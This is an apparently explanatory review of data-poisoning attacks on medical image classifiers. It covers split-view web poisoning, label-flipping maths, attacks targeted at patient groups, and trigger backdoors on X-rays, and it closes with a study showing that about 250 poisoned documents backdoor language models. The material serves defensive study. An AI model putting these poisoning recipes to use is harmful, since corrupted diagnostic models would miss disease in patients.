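Merging datasets spreads their faults. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers had few X-rays of the new disease, so they combined several open collections into one called COVIDx. One of its sources, the COVID-19 Image Data Collection, took images from websites and published papers. *Vulnerability of deep neural networks for detecting COVID-19 cases* (Hirano, Koga and Takemoto, 2020) used a copy of COVIDx downloaded in May 2020 to test evasion attacks. That copy had 13,569 training images, but only 152 showed COVID-19.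 Fifteen poisoned images in the COVID-19 class would have made up about a tenth of that class but only 0.1 per cent of the training set.

*Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) found similar problems in a collection of brain tumour scans. Of its 1,600 test images, 569 had a near-duplicate in the training set. Ten duplicate pairs in the collection carried conflicting labels, so at least one label in each pair was probably wrong. Nothing suggests an attack here either, but duplicates between training and test sets could help conceal one. If both copies of an image have the same false label, a model that repeats that label in testing is marked correct.

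### Images collected from the web

Some of the largest image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions. LAION-400M, for example, has about 400 million. Each developer downloads the pictures separately, perhaps years after the maintainer compiled the list. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how an attacker could exploit that delay. When a website's owner stops paying for its domain name, anyone can buy the name and put a different picture at the old address. Anyone who downloads the dataset after that gets the attacker's picture, with the original caption, instead of the one the maintainer saw. The paper calls this split-view poisoning.

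"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" estimated that 60 dollars a year would buy control of at least 0.01 per cent of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets that list the web addresses and captions of images. In LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. The attacker can't edit the captions but can buy domains whose captions already suit the attack. To test whether this was enough, the researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. They succeeded in making the model misclassify a particular image in 60 per cent of attempts. The replacement images don't have to match their captions, because nobody can check hundreds of millions of images by hand.

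Carlini and colleagues also bought some of the expired domains and recorded requests for images without supplying any. They counted more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned. They then searched two of the datasets for domains where both the owner and the images had changed, and found no evidence that anyone had carried out the attack.

The researchers alerted the maintainers of all ten datasets they studied. Six of the datasets now come with a cryptographic hash for each image, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all. The most popular download tool has an option to check these hashes. Checking them stops split-view poisoning but also rejects images with harmless changes, such as resizing. In one dataset of 3.3 million images from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023 but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes, so a developer who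 enforced the check would lose more than half of the available images. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

A hash also offers no protection if the picture was already poisoned when the maintainer first collected it. LAION later removed 2,236 links from its larger LAION-5B list in a search for child sexual abuse material. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) reports that LAION found them by comparison with hashes of known illegal content. A newly made poisoned image would not match those hashes.

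Carlini and colleagues described a second attack on datasets that take periodic snapshots of pages the public can edit. The attacker makes a false edit just before the snapshot, so it stays in the dataset even if a moderator reverses it minutes later. They estimated that an attacker could poison up to 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia's articles this way, if Wikipedia did not block the accounts or limit their edits. One defence is to hold each snapshot back so that moderators have time to reverse false edits. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share they catch from 50 to 90 per cent. A medical archive that accepts public uploads could use a similar delay.

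None of the ten datasets was medical, but researchers have built pathology datasets from social media. OpenPath (2023) pairs microscope images with text from Twitter posts, and Quilt-1M (2023) draws mostly on teaching videos from YouTube. The person who posts a picture usually also supplies the description, and so controls both the image and its label. A reviewer can judge whether the picture looks like stained tissue and whether the description is plausible, but cannot see the original slide or the patient's final pathology report.

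### Contributions from many hospitals

A hospital usually supplies both images and diagnoses, often in large batches. To contribute to the ISIC archive, a user creates an account, accepts the terms of use, and uploads a zip file of images with a spreadsheet of information about them. ISIC welcomes anything from a research dataset to a single rare case. It screens all incoming images for privacy and quality, and says that recognised melanoma experts have vetted the clinical information accompanying most of them.

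*The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images* (2018) describes a final manual check of the collection, which is also in the ISIC archive. Reviewers excluded images that were out of focus, showed jewellery or tattoos, or were of the wrong type, and they corrected poor colours. The paper does not list wrong diagnoses among the problems they looked for in this check.

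*BCN20000* (2019) describes a collection from the Hospital Clínic de Barcelona in which 19,424 images were linked to a reference database, and several readers then judged whether each diagnosis was plausible. A reader would probably catch a textbook melanoma labeled "harmless mole", but might miss a less typical melanoma because many harmless moles look similar to it. Readers also cannot tell whether someone changed the entry in the reference database.

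Later users tend to rely on these early checks. Images from the Barcelona hospital make up most of ISIC's 2019 challenge data, which are now part of the global dermatology atlas. A false diagnosis that the first readers missed could therefore end up in collections whose builders never had contact with the hospital.

In federated learning, where hospitals share model updates instead of images, a compromised hospital can poison its own images or alter the update directly. The coordinator has less to inspect than the maintainer of an image archive because it receives only numerical updates, not the images behind them. Abtahi and colleagues note that the attacker can't see the other hospitals' data either.

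### How far expert review and restricted access help

A dataset from a single hospital is closed to outside contributors. The chest X-rays in MIMIC-CXR, for example, all come from one medical centre in Boston, and the labels come from its radiologists' reports. An outsider would have to break into the hospital's systems to poison the original dataset, but an employee might be able to do so without breaking in.

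Access rules offer limited protection against poisoning. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (2019) explains that researchers must sign an agreement not to share the data, and that access to the full reports also requires a training course. These rules protect patients by limiting who can download the files, but they don't ensure that the files are sound, and they haven't stopped people from publishing copies. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues found 13 MIMIC-CXR datasets on Kaggle and an undocumented one on Hugging Face. Editors at PhysioNet, the platform that hosts the original, do vet each new dataset and may send it back if expected information is missing.

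Biopsies give the strongest labels for skin cancer because they don't depend on how a lesion looks in a photograph, so an honest hospital that uses them avoids the errors that annotators share. But the dataset's maintainer receives only the diagnosis, not the tissue or the laboratory report. If the contributor lies, an expert who sees only the photograph will have trouble detecting the lie, since doctors order biopsies because appearance can mislead. A maintainer could ask for a sample of the original laboratory reports, but privacy rules may make that difficult.

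Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues also doubt that commercial diagnostic systems rely solely on open datasets. Companies can buy images and labels under contracts that set quality standards, so faults in Kaggle copies may affect academic models more than hospital products. But a buyer still has to trust the supplier, and could unknowingly pay for data that came partly from a public source. *DIPBox* (2026), a study of datasets that people rebuild from others' samples and publish as new, found signs that one dataset with a restrictive licence contained samples from an older collection. The practice was more common where the original licence was permissive or missing.

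## How wrong labels degrade a diagnosis as their share grows

Colluding annotators can change labels, and a dishonest hospital can submit false ones along with its images. Without a backdoor trigger in the images, the damage depends on how many labels are wrong and which ones. In a training set of 10,000 images, 300 false labels might change almost nothing or might halve a model's sensitivity, depending on which images are mislabeled.

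### What happens with unlimited data

Let η be the probability that a patient has the disease, given everything visible in the image. It might be 0.98 for an obvious pneumonia and 0.4 for a faint shadow. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, training would recover η exactly, because the training set would contain many similar images and a share η of them would be labeled "diseased". A common rule is to flag the patient if the model's score is above 0.5.

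Now suppose someone flips each label with probability ρ, whichever label it is. An image can end up labelled "diseased" because the patient is ill and the label survived, which has probability (1 − ρ)η, or because the patient is healthy and the label changed, which has probability ρ(1 − η). The model therefore learns

(1 − ρ)η + ρ(1 − η) = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)η

If ρ is 20 per cent, a patient with a true probability of 0.9 scores 0.74, and one with a true probability of 0.1 scores 0.26. Every score moves towards 0.5 but none crosses it, and the patients stay in the same order, so accuracy, sensitivity and AUROC don't change. This holds for any ρ below 50 per cent. At 50 per cent every patient scores 0.5, and above 50 per cent the order reverses.

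Only a cutoff of 0.5 has this protection. A screening programme that accepts more false alarms to miss fewer cancers might flag everyone who scores above 0.1. If ρ is 20 per cent, no score is below 0.2, so the model would flag every patient.

An attacker who wants missed diagnoses would flip labels in one direction only. If the attacker changes a random share r of the "diseased" labels to "healthy" and leaves the other labels alone, the model learns (1 − r)η. This exceeds 0.5 only if

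η > 1 / (2(1 − r))

The flips therefore raise the effective cutoff. The table shows the effect on an invented set of 10,000 images, 1,000 of which come from patients with the disease. The value of η is 0.95 for 400 images, 0.70 for 300, 0.60 for 300, 0.13 for 1,000 and 0.0125 for the remaining 8,000. The last three columns compare the model's answers with the correct diagnoses.

| Diseased labels flipped | Share of all labels | Effective cutoff | Sensitivity | Accuracy | AUROC |
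|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.50 | 77% | 95.4% | 0.93 |
| 10% | 1% | 0.56 | 77% | 95.4% | 0.93 |
| 20% | 2% | 0.63 | 59% | 94.8% | 0.93 |
| 30% | 3% | 0.71 | 38% | 93.6% | 0.93 |
| 50% | 5% | 1.00 | 0% | 90.0% | 0.93 |

Flipping 30 per cent of the diseased labels, or 3 per cent of all labels, halves the sensitivity but lowers accuracy by less than 2 percentage points. Once half the diseased labels are wrong, the model flags nobody, because a patient would need a probability of disease above 1 to be flagged. It still classifies the 9,000 healthy people correctly. AUROC doesn't change, because the model ranks the patients in the same order.

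If an attack causes errors only among patients with the disease, overall accuracy can't fall by more than their share of the test set. That limit is 10 percentage points in this example and would be 1 point for a disease that affects one patient in a hundred. *Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) states this as a bound that holds for any model and any attack, but the bound fails if the poisoning also causes errors in other classes.

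A contaminated test set hides even more of the damage. If the attacker also flips half the diseased labels there, only 5 per cent of the test images are still labelled "diseased", so a model that flags nobody agrees with 95 per cent of the labels. The unpoisoned model scored almost the same, 95.4 per cent, on correct labels.

Dahme's own experiment used recordings of street traffic. He relabelled 48 trucks as cars, which was 0.5 per cent of the dataset, and the trained network classified 95.7 per cent of trucks as cars while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6 per cent. Those 48 recordings were about a quarter of the trucks in the training set, and the formula predicts a much milder effect at that share. The class was tiny, which may explain some of the difference. But Dahme also reports flipping 192 labels in a class with only about 182 training recordings, so his figures need independent checking.

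Uniform one-way flips only work against a fixed cutoff, so developers can counter them by choosing the cutoff after training. For example, they can maximise Youden's J, which is sensitivity minus the share of healthy people whom the model wrongly flags. The best cutoff then falls along with the scores. With unlimited data, this works even if the labels used to choose the cutoff contain the same flips, because the flips shrink J by the same factor at every cutoff.

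### Where limited data and memorisation break the prediction

Real datasets are finite, and wrong labels increase the number of images a model needs. When every label is correct, the average label (coded 1 for diseased and 0 for healthy) differs by 1 between sick and healthy patients. If a share ρ of the labels in each group is flipped at random, the difference shrinks to 1 − 2ρ. Chance error in an average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of images, so a model needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ρ)² times as many images to detect the smaller difference equally reliably. That is 2.8 times as many when 20 per cent of labels are wrong, 6.25 times at 30 per cent and 25 times at 40 per cent.

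Wrong labels do the most harm when a disease is rare. If 100 of 10,000 patients have the disease and 2 per cent of all labels are flipped at random, about 198 healthy people will be labelled "diseased", alongside 98 patients who have it, so two-thirds of the positive labels will be wrong. With unlimited data, a model would still learn to distinguish diseased from healthy patients, but a network with 98 genuine examples may not.

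Memorisation causes a different kind of damage. The theory assumes that correct labels on many similar images outweigh a wrong label on one. In a small dataset there may be no similar images, and the network trains on the same wrong label in every epoch until it learns to reproduce that label.

Some of the clearest evidence comes from a small, early experiment in *Epoch-wise label attacks for robustness against label noise* (Gündel and Maier, 2019). Gündel and Maier took 800 chest X-rays, about half of which showed tuberculosis, and trained a network on 70 per cent of them to recognise the disease. In one set of runs, they flipped a share of the labels once, before training. In another, they chose new labels to flip at random in every epoch, so an image mislabelled in one epoch usually had the right label in the next. The table gives the AUROC on test images with correct labels.

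| Share flipped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same flips throughout | 0.924 | 0.894 | 0.835 | 0.809 | 0.791 | 0.775 | – |
| New flips each epoch | 0.924 | 0.901 | 0.917 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.639 | 0.475 |

The second row closely resembles the ideal case. Performance holds with up to 40 per cent of labels wrong and collapses at 50, because each image's errors average out over the epochs and the network has no fixed wrong label to memorise. With permanent flips, performance declines from the start. By the rule above, 560 training images with 30 per cent of labels wrong contain about as much information as 90 correctly labelled ones.

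Labels flipped at a rate of 50 per cent contain no information, so the AUROC of 0.775 in the first row can't have come from them. Gündel and Maier used correct labels for the 80 images that helped them choose which epoch's model to keep, and this probably let them pick one that happened to work. A developer whose whole dataset is contaminated would have no correctly labelled images for making that choice. The test set also had only about 160 images, so differences of 0.02 or 0.03 could be due to chance.

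### Larger experiments on tissue, skin, blood and CT

Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*. They trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on several public collections of medical images after making 20, 50 or 90 per cent of the labels wrong. Some of the wrong labels were random, and others were plausible mistakes. To produce the plausible ones, they trained a second network on correct labels and used the wrong diagnoses to which it gave the highest probability for each image.

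The table gives accuracy in per cent on correctly labelled test images. The first number in each cell is from the best epoch and the second is the average of the last five.

| Images | Wrong labels | 20% wrong | 50% wrong | 90% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal tissue, 9 classes | Random | 94.4 / 84.0 | 93.8 / 52.3 | 13.4 / 10.2 |
| Colorectal tissue, 9 classes | Plausible | 93.3 / 86.0 | 76.6 / 56.5 | 20.8 / 15.1 |
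| Skin lesions, 7 classes | Plausible | 80.6 / 80.0 | 69.6 / 55.4 | 22.2 / 16.7 |
| Blood cells | Plausible | 94.7 / 93.3 | 75.2 / 63.8 | 17.4 / 7.7 |
| Organs on abdominal CT, 11 classes | Plausible | 90.2 / 88.1 | 68.2 / 65.8 | 27.6 / 14.9 |

In the first row, where half the labels were random, the network classified 93.8 per cent of tissue images correctly at its best epoch, but fell to 52.3 per cent with further training. It had learned what the tissue types look like before it memorised the individual wrong labels. Picking the best epoch requires correct test labels, which a developer may not have. But when Ma and colleagues chose the epoch using a validation set with the same wrong labels, the network still reached 93.0 per cent. Stopping training at the right time therefore prevents most of the harm from random errors.

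A model that sorts images into nine tissue types can still work when 50 per cent of its training labels are wrong, although the formula, which is for two classes, predicts total failure at that point. Random errors are spread across the eight wrong types, so the correct label is still at least eight times as common as any single wrong one. At 90 per cent, the correct label has lost most or all of that lead, and the network does little better than guessing.

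When labelling errors are plausible, most of the wrong labels for a tissue type with one close lookalike will name that lookalike. If 50 per cent of labels are wrong, the lookalike's label can be as common as the correct one, which is why the best accuracy on colorectal tissue drops to 76.6 per cent. Stopping training early doesn't solve the problem, because the network learns the consistent pattern in the wrong labels like any other. An attacker who wants to fool a human reviewer would also choose plausible labels.

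The researchers tested ten training methods designed to withstand wrong labels. Several helped a lot on the tissue images, but results on skin lesions were worse, at least when few labels were wrong. One method, Co-teaching, trains two networks side by side, and each picks the images with the lowest loss for the other to learn from, on the assumption that a high loss means a wrong label. Images of rare lesions also have a high loss, because the networks have seen few of them. With 20 per cent wrong labels, Co-teaching discarded every correctly labelled image of two rare classes early in training, and its accuracy on both was zero. Its best overall accuracy was 74.4 per cent, compared with 80.6 per cent for ordinary training. A developer who uses such a method to defend against label flipping could end up with a model that misses a rare disease, even if nobody has attacked the data.

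### Flips aimed at one group of patients

The formula for one-way flips also applies separately to each group of patients, provided the model can recognise the group from the image. If an attacker flips half of women's pneumonia labels and none of men's, women's scores are half what they should be and men's are correct. Choosing a better cutoff doesn't fix this, because both groups share it. At a cutoff of 0.3, the model flags men whose true probability of pneumonia is above 0.3, but flags women only if theirs is above 0.6.

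Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, tested this on 26,684 chest X-rays with the neural network DenseNet-121. In one group at a time, defined by age, sex or both, they changed between 5 and 100 per cent of the pneumonia labels to "no finding" in the training and validation data. They kept the test labels correct and set the diagnostic cutoff with Youden's J.

Raising the share of flipped labels made the model miss more pneumonia in every group reported. To compare groups, the researchers fitted a curve to the difference between each group's miss rate and that of the whole test set as the share of flips grew. A steeper curve means a more vulnerable group. The steepness was 3.91 for women and 3.59 for men. Among age groups, it was lowest for patients aged 40 to 60 (0.94) and highest for those under 20 (3.85). The researchers left out patients over 80 because there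 were too few.

The flips also affected patients similar to those targeted. When the researchers targeted people aged 60 to 80 (2.54), diagnoses also got worse for those aged 40 to 60 (1.74). The bias persisted in X-rays from other hospitals. For the model trained with women's labels flipped, the steepness was 3.18 on the CheXpert collection and 3.12 on MIMIC-CXR.

These attacks can noticeably lower a model's overall performance when the targeted group is large and many of its labels are flipped, although Kulkarni and colleagues describe them as undetectable because overall performance holds up. If half of all pneumonia patients belong to the targeted group, a 50-point fall in the group's sensitivity lowers overall sensitivity by 25 points. If one in twenty belongs to it, overall sensitivity falls by 2.5 points, which a developer could easily miss. The researchers' measure also exaggerates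 how far the harm is confined to the targeted group. It compares each group with the overall average, so when the model performs worse than average for women, it must perform better than average for men, even if it has also become worse for men. A developer with correct test labels could find the problem by calculating sensitivity separately for each group, but many datasets lack patients' age and sex.

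These results give little support to Abtahi and colleagues' pneumonia scenario. If the targeted group has 5,000 correctly labelled pneumonia cases, as in the earlier example, 250 mislabelled cases would make up only about 5 per cent of the group's pneumonia total. With unlimited data, they would raise the effective cutoff only from 0.50 to 0.525. To raise it to 0.71, the attacker would need more than 2,000 false labels.

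### Mislabelled drusen and a guaranteed limit

An experiment shows the damage from one attack, but a cleverer attack might do worse. In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) calculated a limit on the damage that any attack of a given size can do. One of their tests used OCT-MNIST, a set of small optical coherence tomography scans, which show the layers of the retina in cross-section. Its rarest class is drusen, deposits under the retina that can be an early sign of macular degeneration.

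The researchers first trained a small network to separate healthy retinas from those with two other diseases, using no scans of drusen. They then retrained its last part on batches of 6,000 scans, half of them showing drusen, and assumed that an attacker might have mislabelled some of the drusen scans. A clinic that retrains a working model on outside data about a rare disease would be in a similar position.

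The calculation follows training step by step. For a single output, the gradient of the loss is p − y, where p is the predicted probability of disease and y is the label, 1 for diseased and 0 for healthy. Flipping the label changes this gradient by exactly 1 for any image. If an attacker flips 600 labels in a batch of 6,000, the average gradient at the output changes by at most 600/6,000, or 0.1. The software traces such limits back through the network and calculates the lowest and highest value each parameter could have after this step. It repeats this for every batch, starting from the ranges the previous batch left. At the end, it finds the lowest accuracy that any parameters within the ranges could produce. Every attack of that size leads to parameters within the ranges, so none can push accuracy below this figure.

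The guaranteed accuracy fell as the number of possible label flips grew. At about 600 mislabelled scans per batch, or 20 per cent of the drusen scans, it had dropped to the accuracy of the original model, which was trained without drusen scans. With fewer wrong labels, adding the suspect data is guaranteed to be at least as good as leaving it out. Beyond that point there is no such guarantee, although the model may still perform well.

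Sosnin and colleagues also ran a real attack by labelling a random selection of the drusen scans as healthy. Accuracy dropped significantly but stayed above the guaranteed minimum. That minimum is usually too pessimistic, because the calculation allows every parameter to take its worst value at once, which no real attack could achieve. The researchers say that useful guarantees often require larger batches and fewer epochs than usual, and the guarantees weaken in deeper networks and with more than two classes. They also assume that the attacker can alter only a limited number of scans per batch, so someone who contributes a block of mislabelled scans stays within the limit only if the training program spreads them across batches.

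### Why tolerance of random errors doesn't cover chosen ones

Several early papers concluded that wrong labels hardly affect neural networks. *DeepShadows* (2020) describes a network that separates faint galaxies from artefacts in telescope images. Flipping up to 33 per cent of its training labels made no significant difference. *Learning Image Labels On-the-fly for Training Robust Classification Models* (2020) reports that chest X-ray networks trained on four different sets of automatic labels performed about equally well. Those four sets came from only two labelling programs, though, with each program's uncertain cases counted as positive in one set and negative in the other.

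*Understanding the Security of Deepfake Detection* (2021) reports the result that most clearly matches the theory. Its classifier, which separates real faces from computer-generated ones, lost only 0.07 in accuracy when 37.5 per cent of the training labels were wrong. With half of them wrong, it classified every face as real.

*Deep learning with noisy labels in medical prediction problems* (2024), a review of earlier studies, found that most of them reported substantial harm when developers did nothing about wrong labels. It cites Samala and colleagues, who found that 10 per cent wrong labels greatly increased a network's errors on new data, and Jang and colleagues, who found that randomly flipping 2 per cent of labels significantly reduced accuracy on chest X-rays. The theory predicts that 2 per cent would have almost no effect for a common disease. But chest X-ray datasets often include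 rare findings, and for these, flipping 2 per cent of labels can make most of the positive labels wrong.

The effect of wrong labels also depends on the type of model. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusaqer, 2026) compared three older, simpler kinds of classifier on small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing (Fashion-MNIST). Each dataset had 8,000 training images in ten classes. The table gives the percentage accuracy after random label flips.

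| Images | Model | No flips | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Logistic regression | 90.1 | 87.7 | 85.9 | 83.0 |
| Digits | Linear support vector machine | 84.0 | 81.3 | 80.5 | 79.1 |
| Digits | Random forest | 94.8 | 94.2 | 94.4 | 94.0 |
| Clothing | Logistic regression | 83.0 | 81.1 | 79.8 | 78.0 |
| Clothing | Linear support vector machine | 76.7 | 71.5 | 70.1 | 70.7 |
| Clothing | Random forest | 84.6 | 83.9 | 84.0 | 84.4 |

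The random forest, which takes a vote among 100 decision trees, hardly changed. The other two models lost between 5 and 7 points when 20 per cent of the labels were wrong. Khan and Abusaqer ran each test once on 2,000 images, so differences of less than a point mean little. They didn't test any neural networks.

The ranking of models by their robustness to wrong labels doesn't carry over to other data. In *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack*, Bhargava and Stamp (2025) trained models to sort malicious software into families and found the random forest the least robust. A support vector machine kept almost all its accuracy until more than 60 per cent of the labels were wrong. Two image networks were fragile, but they used pictures of the software while the support vector machine used word-frequency features, so the form of the data may account for some of the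 difference.

All these experiments flipped labels at random, but an attacker can choose which ones to flip. In the earlier example of 10,000 images with 1,000 diseased patients, suppose that 300 of those patients have a form of the disease that looks different. Flipping 300 labels at random across the whole dataset gives a ρ of 3 per cent, which has no effect with unlimited data, while spreading 300 flips over the diseased patients halves the sensitivity in the earlier table. If the attacker instead mislabels all 300 patients with the unusual form, r is 100 per cent for that form and no cutoff will restore sensitivity to it, but the other 700 patients get the same diagnoses as before. An annotator who can recognise the unusual form could pick out these images by eye.

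An attacker with more technical skill can search for the labels that do the most harm when flipped. According to Goldblum and colleagues, Biggio and colleagues compared random with deliberately chosen flips in 2011 and showed that chosen flips could poison support vector machines even when the training method was meant to withstand wrong labels. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (2018) describes a similar attack that degraded a linear classifier on three datasets, one of them on breast cancer. Both attacks targeted models far simpler than the networks that read scans, so they don't show how much more damage chosen flips would do to those networks than random ones.

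## How few poisoned images are enough to plant a backdoor

An attacker who puts false labels on unmarked images may need a great many of them, because the model also learns from correct labels on similar images. If the attacker stamps the images with a mark that appears nowhere else in the dataset, no correct labels counteract the false ones. Abtahi and colleagues claim that 100 to 500 poisoned samples are enough, however large the dataset. Two early experiments on chest X-rays show that backdoors work on medical images, but both used more poisoned images than that. The best evidence that the number needed doesn't depend on the size of the dataset comes from language models.

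### Black squares on chest X-rays

Nwadike and colleagues used the NIH collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, where each X-ray can have labels for up to 14 diseases. They stamped a small black square on 40 per cent of the training images and relabelled those images as showing only the target disease. They then trained DenseNet-121 four times from different random starting points. In their scenario, the attacker only adds data and doesn't know how the developer will train the model.

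The table gives the highest value each measure reached in any epoch, averaged over the four runs. The success columns use two thresholds for the probability that the model must give the target disease. The last column measures how well the model still recognises a patient's real diseases in a stamped image, so a low figure is good for the attacker.

| Trigger | Success (probability at least 0.6) | Success (probability at least 0.9) | AUROC, clean images | AUROC, stamped images with true labels |
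|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | 57.4% | 26.8% | 0.846 | 0.848 |
| 1 pixel | 100% | 100% | 0.824 | 0.824 |
| 2 × 2 pixels | 100% | 100% | 0.824 | 0.824 |
| 3 × 3 pixels | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.851 | 0.704 |
| 4 × 4 pixels | 100% | 99.7% | 0.850 | 0.727 |

Even the unpoisoned model often met the looser standard, so the stricter one gives a clearer comparison. Poisoning raised the success rate by the stricter standard from 26.8 per cent to nearly 100 per cent, and it hardly changed performance on clean images.

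Reporting the best epoch makes the smallest triggers look more effective than they are, because an attacker who only contributes data can't choose when training stops. In the last column, the highest value is the attacker's worst result, and for triggers one or two pixels wide it equals the AUROC on clean images. The model therefore probably read stamped images about as well as unmarked ones in at least one epoch. Even the three-pixel square at the centre of the image had a success rate of only 67.4 per cent in its worst epoch by the stricter standard, and results varied widely between runs.

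Nwadike and colleagues also produced saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the model's answer. In their example, the highlighted area moved from the lungs to the breastbone, where the square was. The square also worked at random positions, with a success rate of 96.3 to 99.4 per cent by the looser standard, so an attacker wouldn't need to place it precisely.

The experiment is little help in judging how few images are enough, because a single contributor to a pooled dataset is unlikely to supply 40 per cent of it. The researchers don't give the size of their training set, but 40 per cent of the whole collection would be 44,848 images.

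*Poisoned Lung* (2026), an executive master's thesis from Aalborg University, also used the NIH X-rays and tested three kinds of trigger: a patch of pixels, a smooth warp of the image, and a change to its frequency components, which describe the image as a sum of fine and coarse patterns. It found that a backdoored model could keep its high overall performance. A defence that shrinks and pads each image stopped some of the attacks, depending on the trigger.

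### A COVID-19 detector before and after clean retraining

Matsuo and Takemoto (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks to Deep Neural Network-Based System for COVID-19 Detection*, needed far fewer poisoned images. They attacked COVID-Net, an open-source network that sorts chest X-rays into normal, COVID-19 and other pneumonia. They took a finished model that was 94.3 per cent accurate and trained it for another 50 epochs on 6,978 X-rays. They had stamped 698 of these, or 10 per cent, with a nearly white square five pixels wide towards the lower right. They ran the attack once for each class, labelling all the stamped images as that class.

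They then tested whether the backdoor would survive if another developer downloaded and adapted the poisoned model. They trained the model for 20 more epochs on 6,980 other X-rays, all clean.

Matsuo and Takemoto's success rate is the share of all 150 stamped test images that the model assigned to the target class. A third of those images already belonged to that class, so a perfect model without a backdoor would have scored 33 per cent. The usual attack success rate excludes those images, but their figures give a lower limit for it. For example, after clean retraining, the model called 80.7 per cent of the stamped images normal, or 121 of 150. At most 50 of these were normal, so the model must have misclassified at least 71 of the other 100 as normal. The table uses this correction.

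| Target class | Attack success after poisoning | Clean accuracy | Attack success after clean retraining | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | at least 99% | 88.7% | at least 71% | 91.3% |
| Pneumonia | at least 99% | 78.7% | at least 40% | 96.0% |
| COVID-19 | 100% | 87.3% | at least 60% | 90.7% |

When the target was "normal", about 400 of the stamped X-rays were normal and correctly labeled. About 300 had false labels, and only 25 of those showed COVID-19. The model still classified at least 49 of the 50 stamped COVID-19 test images as normal. It had evidently learned to associate the stamp with "normal" as a general rule, which it applied to patients it had never seen.

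This attack would have been easier to notice than the one on the NIH X-rays. When the target was pneumonia, clean accuracy fell by more than 15 percentage points, partly because the model mistook unmarked COVID-19 images for other pneumonia. Matsuo and Takemoto suggest that the poisoned labels shifted the boundary between the two diseases because their images look so alike. Retraining on clean images restored accuracy, which supports their explanation.

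Clean retraining weakened the backdoors without removing them. Goldblum and colleagues had found that retraining every layer on clean data virtually eliminates a basic backdoor. Matsuo and Takemoto don't mention keeping any layers fixed, so their result suggests that developers can't rely on full retraining to remove a backdoor. Retraining did remove another version of the attack, in which the researchers relabelled stamped images from normal to pneumonia, pneumonia to COVID-19, and COVID-19 to normal. Its success rate fell from 86.7 per cent to about 10 per cent, close to an ordinary error rate.

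In an experiment on PneumoniaMNIST, a collection of very small chest X-rays, poisoning 1 per cent of the training images, or about 47, gave an attack success rate of 98.9 per cent. This result doesn't show whether 47 poisoned images would also be enough in a dataset of a million.

### Where the figure of 200 to 400 images comes from

Abtahi and colleagues, citing the 2019 journal version of *BadNets*, say that it takes about 200 to 400 poisoned images to plant a backdoor in a convolutional network, whether it trains on 10,000 images or a million. The original 2017 paper, by Gu and colleagues, makes no such comparison. Its digit experiments used 60,000 training images, and its traffic-sign experiments used a dataset of 8,612 photographs. The lowest poisoning rate that Gu and colleagues report in the text for their own attacks is 10 per cent, or about 6,000 digit images.

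The attackers in the original *BadNets* experiments also had more control than a contributor would. In some of the digit attacks, they had to change the batch size or the size of the training steps before the network would learn properly. These experiments don't support the figure given by Abtahi and colleagues, though it may have another source, because they list further references in a supplement.

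In tests by Schwarzschild and colleagues, the convex polytope attack became weaker as the number of poisoned images and the size of the dataset grew together. This may be because the attack has no trigger. Its target is an ordinary photograph, so clean, correctly labeled photographs of similar things counteract the attack, and their number grew too.

The hidden-trigger backdoor's success rate rose from 26 to 53 per cent, which fits this explanation. But the success rate of feature collision, which also has no trigger, rose from 46 to 78 per cent, so the absence of a trigger can't be the whole explanation.

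### A nearly constant number in language models

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the claim much more directly in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 language models from scratch. The models ranged from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

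The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. Each began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. A model with the backdoor would write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success.

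With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model with the standard amount of data, and 0.00016 per cent for the largest model. If the attack had needed a fixed share of the data, the largest model would have needed more than 20 times as many poisoned documents as the smallest.

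"Near-constant" is a rough description, because the researchers tested only three numbers of poisoned documents. The minimum could have been 110 documents for one model and 240 for another, and the results would have looked the same.

The larger models trained on more data, which diluted the poisoned documents, but their ability to learn from fewer examples could have offset this. To separate the two effects, Souly and colleagues also trained the 600-million- and 2-billion-parameter models on half and double the standard amount of data. The attack worked about equally well across this fourfold range.

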